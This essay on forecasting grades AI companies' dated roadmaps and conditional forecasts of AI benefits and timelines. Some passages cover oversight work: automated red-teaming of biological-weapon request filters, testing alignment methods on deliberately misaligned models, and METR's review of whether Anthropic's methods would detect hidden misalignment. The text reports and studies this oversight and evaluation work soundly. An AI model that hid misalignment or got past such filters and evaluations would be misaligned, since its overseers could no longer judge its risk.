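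The first error is hard to avoid even for people who know about it. In the earlier example with donors and ministries, four successes would be strong evidence that they were cooperating well, and the fifth step would then have an 89% chance of succeeding. But people have to imagine those successes in advance and revise their views as if they had happened, and people revise too little even after real surprises. Collins reports Tetlock's calculation that after a surprising result, flexible thinkers revised their views about 59% as much as they should have, while those committed to one big idea revised theirs 19% as much.

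Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. An especially bad example, he says, is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his figures did take the earlier steps as given, and that he left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before calling the method a fallacy.

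Kaufman has a point, because the multiplication rule is true and the errors are all in the numbers people use with it. Dropping the method would also lose the list of steps, which is often the most useful part. It seems better to use few steps, include the alternative routes, and make a second estimate directly from the base rate. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one of them needs revising.

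An optimist can make the opposite error by listing many routes to the same outcome, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If each really has a 2% chance, that falls to 18%. Someone who thinks of 10% as "very unlikely" could reach 65% without feeling optimistic about any route.

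### Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

Many professional scenario writers refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford distinguishes approaches based on plausibility, preference and probability. The plausibility approach is sometimes called the Shell approach because Pierre Wack made it popular at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wack wanted scenarios to make managers question their own picture of reality. Probabilities can interfere with that, because managers told that one scenario has a 60% chance may plan for it and ignore the others.

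Climate researchers had a sharper version of this argument. In 2000, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The panel then projected warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in 2001 that policymakers needed to know whether the top of that range was a serious prospect or a remote one. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the odds, people who knew less would.

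Some users would probably treat every scenario as equally likely. If two of six scenarios led to dangerous warming, they would put the chance of it at one in three, but that figure depends only on how many scenarios of each kind the authors happened to write.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences are based on repeated measurements. Nobody can measure how often societies choose one energy system over another in the 21st century, and people may act differently because of the forecast. Both researchers feared that assigning probabilities would give a false impression of precision.

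The history of a later scenario, RCP8.5, suggests that Schneider was right to worry. Climate modellers adopted this pathway around 2011, and its name refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. Its developers presented it as a high-emissions case among futures without climate policy. It appealed to researchers partly because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. But many papers and news reports called it "business as usual", which readers took to mean the future the world was heading for.

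In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised that label, arguing that the pathway would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and that policies at the time would lead to roughly 3°C of warming, not nearly 5°C. Defenders of RCP8.5 replied that total emissions since 2005 had followed it closely, and that it was still useful for studying the next few decades. Both sides can be right, since matching emissions for 15 years doesn't make a pathway a good guide to the following 80.

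A published estimate of, say, 5% would have made it much harder to call the scenario "business as usual". The estimate might also have been wrong, and it would have needed revision as solar power became cheaper. Stating a rough probability still seems better whenever people are likely to base decisions on a scenario. Wack's approach makes more sense in a workshop meant to stretch managers' imaginations. The number should refer to a broad outcome, such as warming above 4°C or a 50% fall in cancer deaths, because the probability of any detailed story is too small to be useful.

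### Conditional questions and markets

Forecasters can also estimate P(Y|X) directly. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accuracy) predicted what would follow in several hypothetical scenarios.

People can also bet on such questions in a conditional prediction market. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if Y happens and nothing if it doesn't, and everyone gets a refund if X never happens. A trader who gives Y a 40% chance if X happens should pay up to 40 cents, whether X is nearly certain or very unlikely, because the only drawback of a refund is the wait. The price therefore estimates P(Y|X) and contains no information about P(X).

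*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why the difference between the price given X and the price given not X may not be the effect of X. A forecaster in 2025 might have expected a worse economy in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections, but only because a bad economy helps the opposition win and may then continue. That forecast would be correct even if a Democratic victory did the economy no harm.

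The same thing could make a useful medicine look harmful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that malaria becomes resistant to existing drugs, and an 80% chance that donors pay for an AI-designed drug if it does, but only a 10% chance if it doesn't. The table shows the chance of a high death toll in 2035 under these invented numbers.

| | Resistance spreads | Resistance doesn't spread | All cases together |
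| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donors pay for the drug | 60% | 10% | 49% |
| Donors don't pay | 90% | 15% | 22% |

The drug cuts the risk by a third whether or not resistance spreads. But a market on only the last column would correctly put the chance of a high death toll at 49% if donors pay and 22% if they don't. A minister who thought the difference between those prices was caused by the drug would cancel it.

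One remedy is to ask about each combination of circumstances separately, as in the middle columns. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but perhaps not for AI. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, though, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, found them significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is now using a strategy game, Freeciv, to test whether AI can forecast causes. Unlike with an election, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

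#### A market that assumes success

In 2023, users of the prediction site Manifold traded on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come to have an "okay" outcome, assuming it did. Early prices put 12% on AI developing gradually enough for people to fix each problem before it became deadly, 10% on early AI making civilisation saner and better at coordinating, and 8% on a simple training method just working.

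These figures rank the routes to an okay outcome but don't measure how likely that outcome is, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree on all of them. The gradual route has a total chance of about 11% if the chance of an okay outcome is 90%, and about 1% if that chance is 10%.

The ranking also depends on what counts as "okay". The question set the threshold at 20% of the value that the future could have had, and some readers objected that a tiny fraction of that value would still be wonderful for everyone alive. A looser definition would include more futures and might put a different route first. The answers also overlapped, since AI could develop gradually and make people better at coordinating. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle the bets, so traders had only a weak reason to get the probabilities right.

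### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

The newest large set of forecasts about the benefits of AI is also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a survey from June and July 2026. The panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated several outcomes under different rates of AI progress up to 2030. The median experts' answers on health were:

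| | Recent figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

These benefits are large, but much smaller than the doubled lifespan that Amodei expects within a decade of powerful AI arriving. The median expert expects 16 more years of life by 2100, and 6 of those would come even with slow progress. Many panelists doubted that new treatments for the infectious diseases would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Others thought AI might reduce that poverty.

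If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than double their recent rate, and gives a one in ten chance of at least 10%. Developing economies would grow at close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s and far below the 20% a year that Amodei called a dream scenario. Life satisfaction would hardly change. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are only 5.5 to 5.6, whatever happens with AI.

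According to the write-up, rapid progress "would increase" life expectancy, but the survey measured a difference between two conditional forecasts. Some of that difference could come from other features of a world where AI advances quickly, such as more money for research of every kind.

Turning these answers into unconditional forecasts requires a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) gives one from a separate survey that ended in February 2026. On average, economists gave a 14% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. If the chance is 14% and every other future resembles the slow scenario, expected deaths from the three diseases in 2050 are 0.14 × 0.5 million + 0.86 × 1.65 million, or about 1.5 million. If the chance is 60%, they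 are just under 1 million. Both figures are somewhat too high because they leave out moderate progress, and they are rough because they combine medians from two surveys.

A figure reported as the probability of a scenario may answer a different question. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier report from the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The report presented one figure as the chance of rapid progress, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back in 2030. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" and an 80% chance that only 5% will. Their median forecast of the share is 5%, though they put the chance of rapid progress at about 20%. The economists' survey avoided this problem by asking for the probability of each scenario.

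If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist in that survey expected US growth of 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.5% overall, but thought anything from 1% to 7% was reasonably likely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the summary, found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. P(X) mattered more in the cancer example near the start, but it seems that people who want to settle their differences about economic growth should spend more of their time on P(Y|X).

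### When very capable AI will arrive

Estimates of when the condition will be met differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, gives 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI, which it defines as affordable AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, and AGI becomes more likely than not by around 2057. The forecast also concerns when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

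Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month. Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

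Recent forecasting errors are a reason to move the dates predicted in surveys earlier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. Alexander says even top forecasters underestimate AI, and gives the example that in the summer of 2026 they put the chance of AI solving one of these problems that year at only 5%.

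This low estimate is part of a pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. That rule covers forecasts of what AI can do, not of when diseases will disappear.

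The choice of arrival date has a large effect on any claim that counts time from the arrival of powerful AI. Suppose a reader fully accepts that some benefit would follow within ten years of that arrival. The benefit would come by 2040 on Patel's view, by 2050 on Erdil's median, and by about 2067 on the panel's forecast without the assumption about 2100. A health ministry planning its 2040 budget could count on the benefit only in the first case.

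## Grading AI companies' dated roadmaps

AI companies describe hopes for everyone else, but they also set goals for their own work, many of them with dates. Some of those dates have passed, so readers can check the record of the companies making today's promises instead of relying on futurists' mistakes from 1967.

A roadmap lists goals, so a missed date doesn't by itself make its author a bad forecaster. Some roadmaps also include a forecast. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company hopes and expects to meet its targets on time or early. Sam Altman was more guarded in October 2025, when he announced two research goals for OpenAI and warned that the company might "totally fail". Neither company set itself a penalty for missing its dates, so the dates are goals rather than commitments.

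### Five tests for a roadmap goal

A reader can grade a goal fairly if its author supplies five things before the deadline:

1. A definition of what will exist or be true
2. A date
3. A measurement, including the score that counts as a pass
4. A grader other than the author
5. A rule for changes, so that nobody can quietly move the date or rewrite the goal

"We will soon make our AI much harder to misuse" fails every test. The company's goal would pass if it instead predicted, for example, that a named laboratory will try 100 attacks of its own choosing on the AI on 1 July 2027, and that no more than two will succeed. The company would also have to announce any change to the goal at least a month before the test and leave the old wording on the page.

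When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days past a three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The extension may have been sensible, and few outsiders would have noticed the lapse if Anthropic had not disclosed it. But meeting a six-month limit later would not show that the company had become more punctual.

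### OpenAI's research intern

Altman's goals were an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He gave no test for whether either had been met. By March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the intern in more detail, as "autonomous" and able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

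On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of the tasks was public six months before the deadline, but OpenAI had replaced "autonomous" with "under human direction", which is easier to achieve.

Much of OpenAI's evidence measures activity. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks on a computer, and an agent-workday is eight hours of it running. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. This shows that researchers found the agents worth running, but an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug.

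Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain results. The success rate generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

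The company published further figures on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same period.

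Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on the pass mark, which it never specified. The company met the goal if the intern only has to complete some research tasks with help, but if the intern has to complete most day-long tasks alone, the company had still missed it a month after declaring success. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a human intern who finished a third of such tasks without help might be doing well. But as Gear Live (2026) points out, OpenAI set and defined the goal, measured its own progress and judged the result. Fortune (2026) reported only that the company had succeeded "according to its own metrics".

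### The automated researcher due in 2028

OpenAI's second goal has the same weakness, and more depends on it. In 2025 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the automated researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. He didn't say how large the projects would have to be or how often the system would have to succeed.

The trend is encouraging for OpenAI. Between March and October, the odds that an agent would finish a four-to-eight-hour task alone rose about 3.6-fold, from roughly 0.15 to 0.54. If the odds kept rising at that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. But this extrapolates from only two points, and a research project is more than a series of day-long tasks, because somebody has to choose the question and notice when an approach is failing.

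Agents did those things least well in 2026. High-level planning made up a tiny share of their output in August, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report complained about the agents' research judgement. That may be changing. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

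OpenAI still has time to make the 2028 goal gradable. It could ask an outside panel to choose 50 research questions, each of which would take a skilled researcher three months, and promise that the system will answer at least 25 to the panel's satisfaction without human help. These numbers are only examples, and a different pass mark might be fairer, but the company must announce one before it knows the result.

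Even a clear success in 2028 wouldn't show that anyone will benefit. OpenAI wrote in September that automated research will produce models that improve human welfare "if it is done responsibly". It said in the same post that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that can then do the same, and that it might not be right to pursue this quickly. OpenAI has set dates for the capability but not for solving the safety problem that the benefit depends on, so meeting the first goal wouldn't make the benefit any less conditional.

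### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It gave the team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher, an idea that is still in the company's current plan.

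The goal passed two of the five tests. It had a date, and it had a grader other than OpenAI, since the company said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This standard is vague, but a company can't declare by itself that it has met it.

OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. This fixed the amount at 20% of what the company had in July 2023, so if OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the same amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. The promise also set no schedule, so a team that received almost nothing in the first year couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken it, because the rest might come later.

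The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

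OpenAI stopped the attempt after ten months, so the end of the team doesn't show that four years was too short. It does show that a distant deadline does little to protect a goal. Nobody had to report progress in 2024. If OpenAI had promised the team, say, 5% of that year's computing power and published the actual share each quarter, the shortfall would have been visible months before the resignations revealed it.

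### Anthropic's public log

Anthropic introduced its roadmap in February 2026, as part of the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and government policy. The company keeps old versions and logs each change. The table gives the main entries from April to October, with a grade for each.

| Goal and target date | What Anthropic logged | Grade |
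| --- | --- | --- |
| Start "moonshot" security projects | 2 April: two projects chosen and begun | Met |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 2 April: report finished on 29 March | Met |
| Set a follow-up goal on data retention | 5 May: no new goal, because other internal processes would drive the work | Dropped |
| Publish proposals for policymakers (1 July 2026) | 8 July: its Advanced AI Framework fulfils the goal | Met |
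| Build a better way of attacking its own safeguards (1 January 2027) | 19 October: done | Met early |
| Finish Phase 1 of the security projects (15 May 2026) | 5 May: moved to 30 September. 19 October: "broadly achieved" | Postponed, then mostly met |
| Uphold Claude's constitution (1 October 2026) | 10 July: one deadline reworded. 19 October: retired | Partly met, then retired |
| Improve security across the company (1 July 2027) | 19 October: two areas added | Enlarged, not yet due |

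Six of these goals had reached an outcome by 19 October. Anthropic met four, finished most of one late and retired one with parts undone. This count excludes the data retention follow-up because the company had only promised to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it made that announcement within the six weeks it had allowed.

Four out of six is better than the roughly 40% of old technology forecasts that came true, but the two figures aren't comparable because Anthropic chose goals that were months away and mostly under its own control, such as writing a report by a deadline.

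#### The goal met early

The safeguards goal is the most gradable on the list. In May, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defined success as a method of "red-teaming", or attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses, that outperformed the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. (A bug bounty pays outsiders who find ways past the safeguards.)

Anthropic then built an automated attacker to test the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic ran it on eight questions from the bounty against each of three generations of filter. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

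This is strong evidence, and Anthropic had named the comparison in advance. But the original goal was about "our systems", while the test covered one kind of safeguard. Anthropic also decided for itself that the machine's findings were more substantial "in aggregate" than the humans', and outsiders can't check that judgement until the company publishes the details it has promised.

#### The goals it moved or retired

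Anthropic announced the delay to the security projects ten days before the deadline, saying it wanted the same people to work on general security first. It also doubted that isolated networks, cut off from the internet, would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments "in the near future", so it hadn't given up. It admitted that it had put most of its effort into the prototypes and hadn't built matching physical security.

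Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious because it can't carry them out. Outsiders will find this rule hard to apply. If Anthropic moves staff from one project to another, the log contains the same sentence whether it found a better use for them or couldn't do both.

Anthropic did less well on its goal of making sure that training follows Claude's constitution, which describes the kind of entity the company wants its AI to be. It had planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of an internal change. In July it reworded this part of the goal so that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new version, which could be much later.

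In October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the whole goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. It had done most of what it promised, including regular alignment assessments. It had also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. But it had stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because early checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping was reasonable, but a strict grader would still mark that part as missed, because the roadmap promised a systematic process and the company no longer runs one.

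### What the log reveals and what it can't

A public log makes it hard to forget a promise. Without it, a reader in December would see only the current list, which no longer mentions a 1 October deadline for the constitution goal. The log also settles small disputes. In July Anthropic changed a stated deadline from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typing error. The change would look suspicious on its own, but the log entry from May already gave 30 September.

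According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has defended the looser wording of Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since nobody planning security for 2027 can know which attacks will matter. A dated log of changes is a good compromise because the company can change its mind and readers can see how often it does, and in which direction.

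Readers can't see the evidence behind most of the grades. Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to protect its secrets and avoid helping attackers. Only employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company see the full version. The biggest security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. If Anthropic reports in July 2027 that it has done so, outsiders will mostly be unable to check.

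Self-grading also doesn't show whether the goals were the right ones. A company could meet every deadline on its roadmap and still be unprepared when the risk arrives. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the big security goal isn't due until July 2027. It also still lists "systematic alignment audits and other measures" for upholding the constitution among the things it expects to have in place, although it has retired that goal and has no other dated goal for alignment.

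### METR's verdict and the condition behind it

Anthropic also publishes reports on how dangerous its models are, and outsiders have begun to grade those. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Many of its claims come with verbal probabilities, which are more informative than "could", such as "very unlikely" for one kind of hidden misalignment and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" for the harm it could do.

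METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

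Their agreement that the risk is low is therefore conditional on AI capabilities staying limited, and AI companies are working hard to increase those capabilities. A headline such as "Outside experts agree that Anthropic's AI is low-risk" would be accurate about July but might already be out of date when people read it.

The condition was already weakening in 2026:

- In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.
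- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
- On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

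A separate METR assessment estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI. The Rundown AI also reports that METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarises the finding as development going twice as fast as the year before.

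That number shows why definitions should be set in advance. In April, Anthropic clarified that its policy's threshold for automated AI research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. METR's interval includes 2. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR measured only clearly defined tasks, and the company had updated the threshold again by August. But when a measurement falls this close to a threshold, whoever can reword the threshold can strongly influence the result.

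#### How independent is METR?

Some critics don't accept METR as an outside grader. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, too many personal ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, ties that would probably require an accountant to decline an audit.

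The terms of access support part of this criticism. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, which was by its own description "relatively lightweight" and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the later assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

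METR did publish harsh criticism, however, and Anthropic removed nothing from the October review. A grader with friends at the company can still tell readers more than the company would. Anthropic also announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. But it could presumably end the arrangement, and METR won't fully be an auditor until a law or contract prevents that.

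### Grades for companies' long-term plans

The Future of Life Institute, which ran the worldbuilding contest described earlier, grades whole companies rather than single goals. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The highest overall scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

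The category closest to a long-term safety plan is "existential safety", which covers how companies prepare for AI that could threaten humanity. Two companies got a D+, one got a D and the other six got an F. On the same scale, these nine grades average 0.4, compared with about 1.6 for sharing information, so the companies did much better at telling people about their work than at showing they could control what they are trying to build.

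The best grade in this category is now a D+. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in the previous edition, in late 2025. A rise this small could easily come from a change in reviewers or indicators, so it is weak evidence of progress.

These grades also have limits. Reviewers relied largely on public documents, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A secretive company might be better prepared than its grade suggests, though it has given no evidence of this. The institute also campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so a company could object to its choice of questions. And the index measures whether a company has a credible plan, not whether it kept to its dates. Readers need both kinds of grade, because a company could do everything it promised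 and still have a poor plan.

### Which goals companies state most precisely

The next table applies the five tests to the main goals from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Goal | Defined in advance? | Date | Pass mark? | Outside grader? | Public log of changes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: research intern | Partly | September 2026 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: automated researcher | Loosely | March 2028 | No | No | No |
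| OpenAI: Superalignment | Loosely | July 2027 | No | Yes, but a vague one | No |
| Anthropic: automated red-teaming | Yes | January 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: upholding the constitution | Yes, as a list of tasks | October 2026 | No | No | Yes |

Every goal has a date, but only one has an outside grader. Anthropic's safety goals are more precise than OpenAI's capability goals, partly because they are less ambitious. Most are commitments to activities, such as publishing a proposal or keeping better records. Superalignment promised a result, AI that people could trust, and results are much harder to define. A precise goal to run more tests would not show how safe the AI will be, just as a count of agent-workdays doesn't show how much the research has improved.

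Companies also measure the same capability in different ways. OpenAI reports how often its agents complete the tasks they receive. Anthropic estimates what share of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervises. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Readers can't convert one company's number into the other's, so they can't use them to tell which company is closer to an automated researcher.

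Companies are usually least precise about public benefits. On its safety policy page, Anthropic writes that AI "could" speed up scientific discovery and revolutionise healthcare, but gives no dates. OpenAI says that automated research "can" lower the cost of advanced AI so that people around the world benefit, but gives no price or year. Both claims are conditional hopes, even though they appear next to goals with deadlines.

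Microsoft is a partial exception. In July 2025 it said it would help 20 million people earn credentials in AI skills within two years, as part of a $4 billion programme called Microsoft Elevate. This goal passes more of the tests than most promises about AI and the public because it has a number and a date, and Microsoft should be able to say by the summer of 2027 whether it succeeded. But a credential is only a step towards a benefit. Someone who earns one may get a better job or may never use it, and Microsoft could reach 20 million people either way. A goal for the benefit itself might be that at least a third of a random sample are using the skills at work a year later, as measured by a university survey.

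Companies have a fair reason to avoid such goals in medicine, where they don't control most of the steps to a cure. They could still set dated goals for the steps they do control. For example, Anthropic or OpenAI could promise to give 100 public hospitals in poor countries free access to its best model by the end of 2027, and to pay an outside group to measure whether patients there did better.

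## What optimistic claims do besides predict

When an AI company publishes a roadmap, it tells its staff what to work on, which makes the company a little more likely to meet its goals. Forecasts aimed at outsiders can have the same effect. If enough investors, suppliers and researchers believe that a technology will exist by 2030, some of them will start building what it needs, and their work raises the chance that the forecast comes true. So a reader estimating the odds also has to consider what the claim will lead people to do.

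### How a promise becomes a requirement

Researchers call the study of this effect the sociology of expectations. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises about technology into requirements, an idea he later developed with Arie Rip. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe a promise-requirement cycle. One of van Lente's examples was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television (HDTV), and Europe's part in that race shows roughly how the cycle works:

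1. Somebody promises a thing that nobody can test yet. Japan's public broadcaster had worked on HDTV since the 1960s, and by the 1980s it was offering its system as a standard for the whole world.
2. Other people put money behind the promise. European governments and electronics companies accepted that HDTV was coming and feared that Japan would control it, so in 1986 they started a joint project to develop a rival system.
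3. The promise becomes a requirement. Once ministers had paid for a European system, engineers had to deliver one, and a company that stayed out had to explain why.
4. People compare the results with the promise. In 1990 an American company proposed a fully digital system, which made the European design look outdated before it had reached many homes.
5. The promise comes true, changes or ends in disappointment. The European Community gave up on its system in 1993, and viewers got digital HDTV some years later.

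Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue before anyone has shown that the product is useful. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that a promise can make a technology look necessary, which helps many separate organisations plan around it. But Borup and Konrad warn that the gap between the promise and the work does not always close. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers who study hype cycles, finds that early hype is often far out of proportion to what follows. Its examples include stem cells and nanotechnology, which attracted an unusual amount of hype, so its finding can't serve as a base rate.

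Something similar may be happening with AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four countries present AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study describes a "lock-in" in which investments must earn returns and promises must be fulfilled. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such visions narrow the choices governments consider. They analysed only one text from each of three camps, so they have better evidence about how campaigners write than about what legislators do.

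### The chip industry's roadmap

Moore's law is an example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He later changed this to every two years. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces how the prediction became self-fulfilling.

In 1992 the American chip industry turned the trend into a shared plan. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes how about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days and set out what the industry would need over the next 15 years. Both men worked for SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, so they had reason to think well of the result, but their account is detailed enough to show how it worked.

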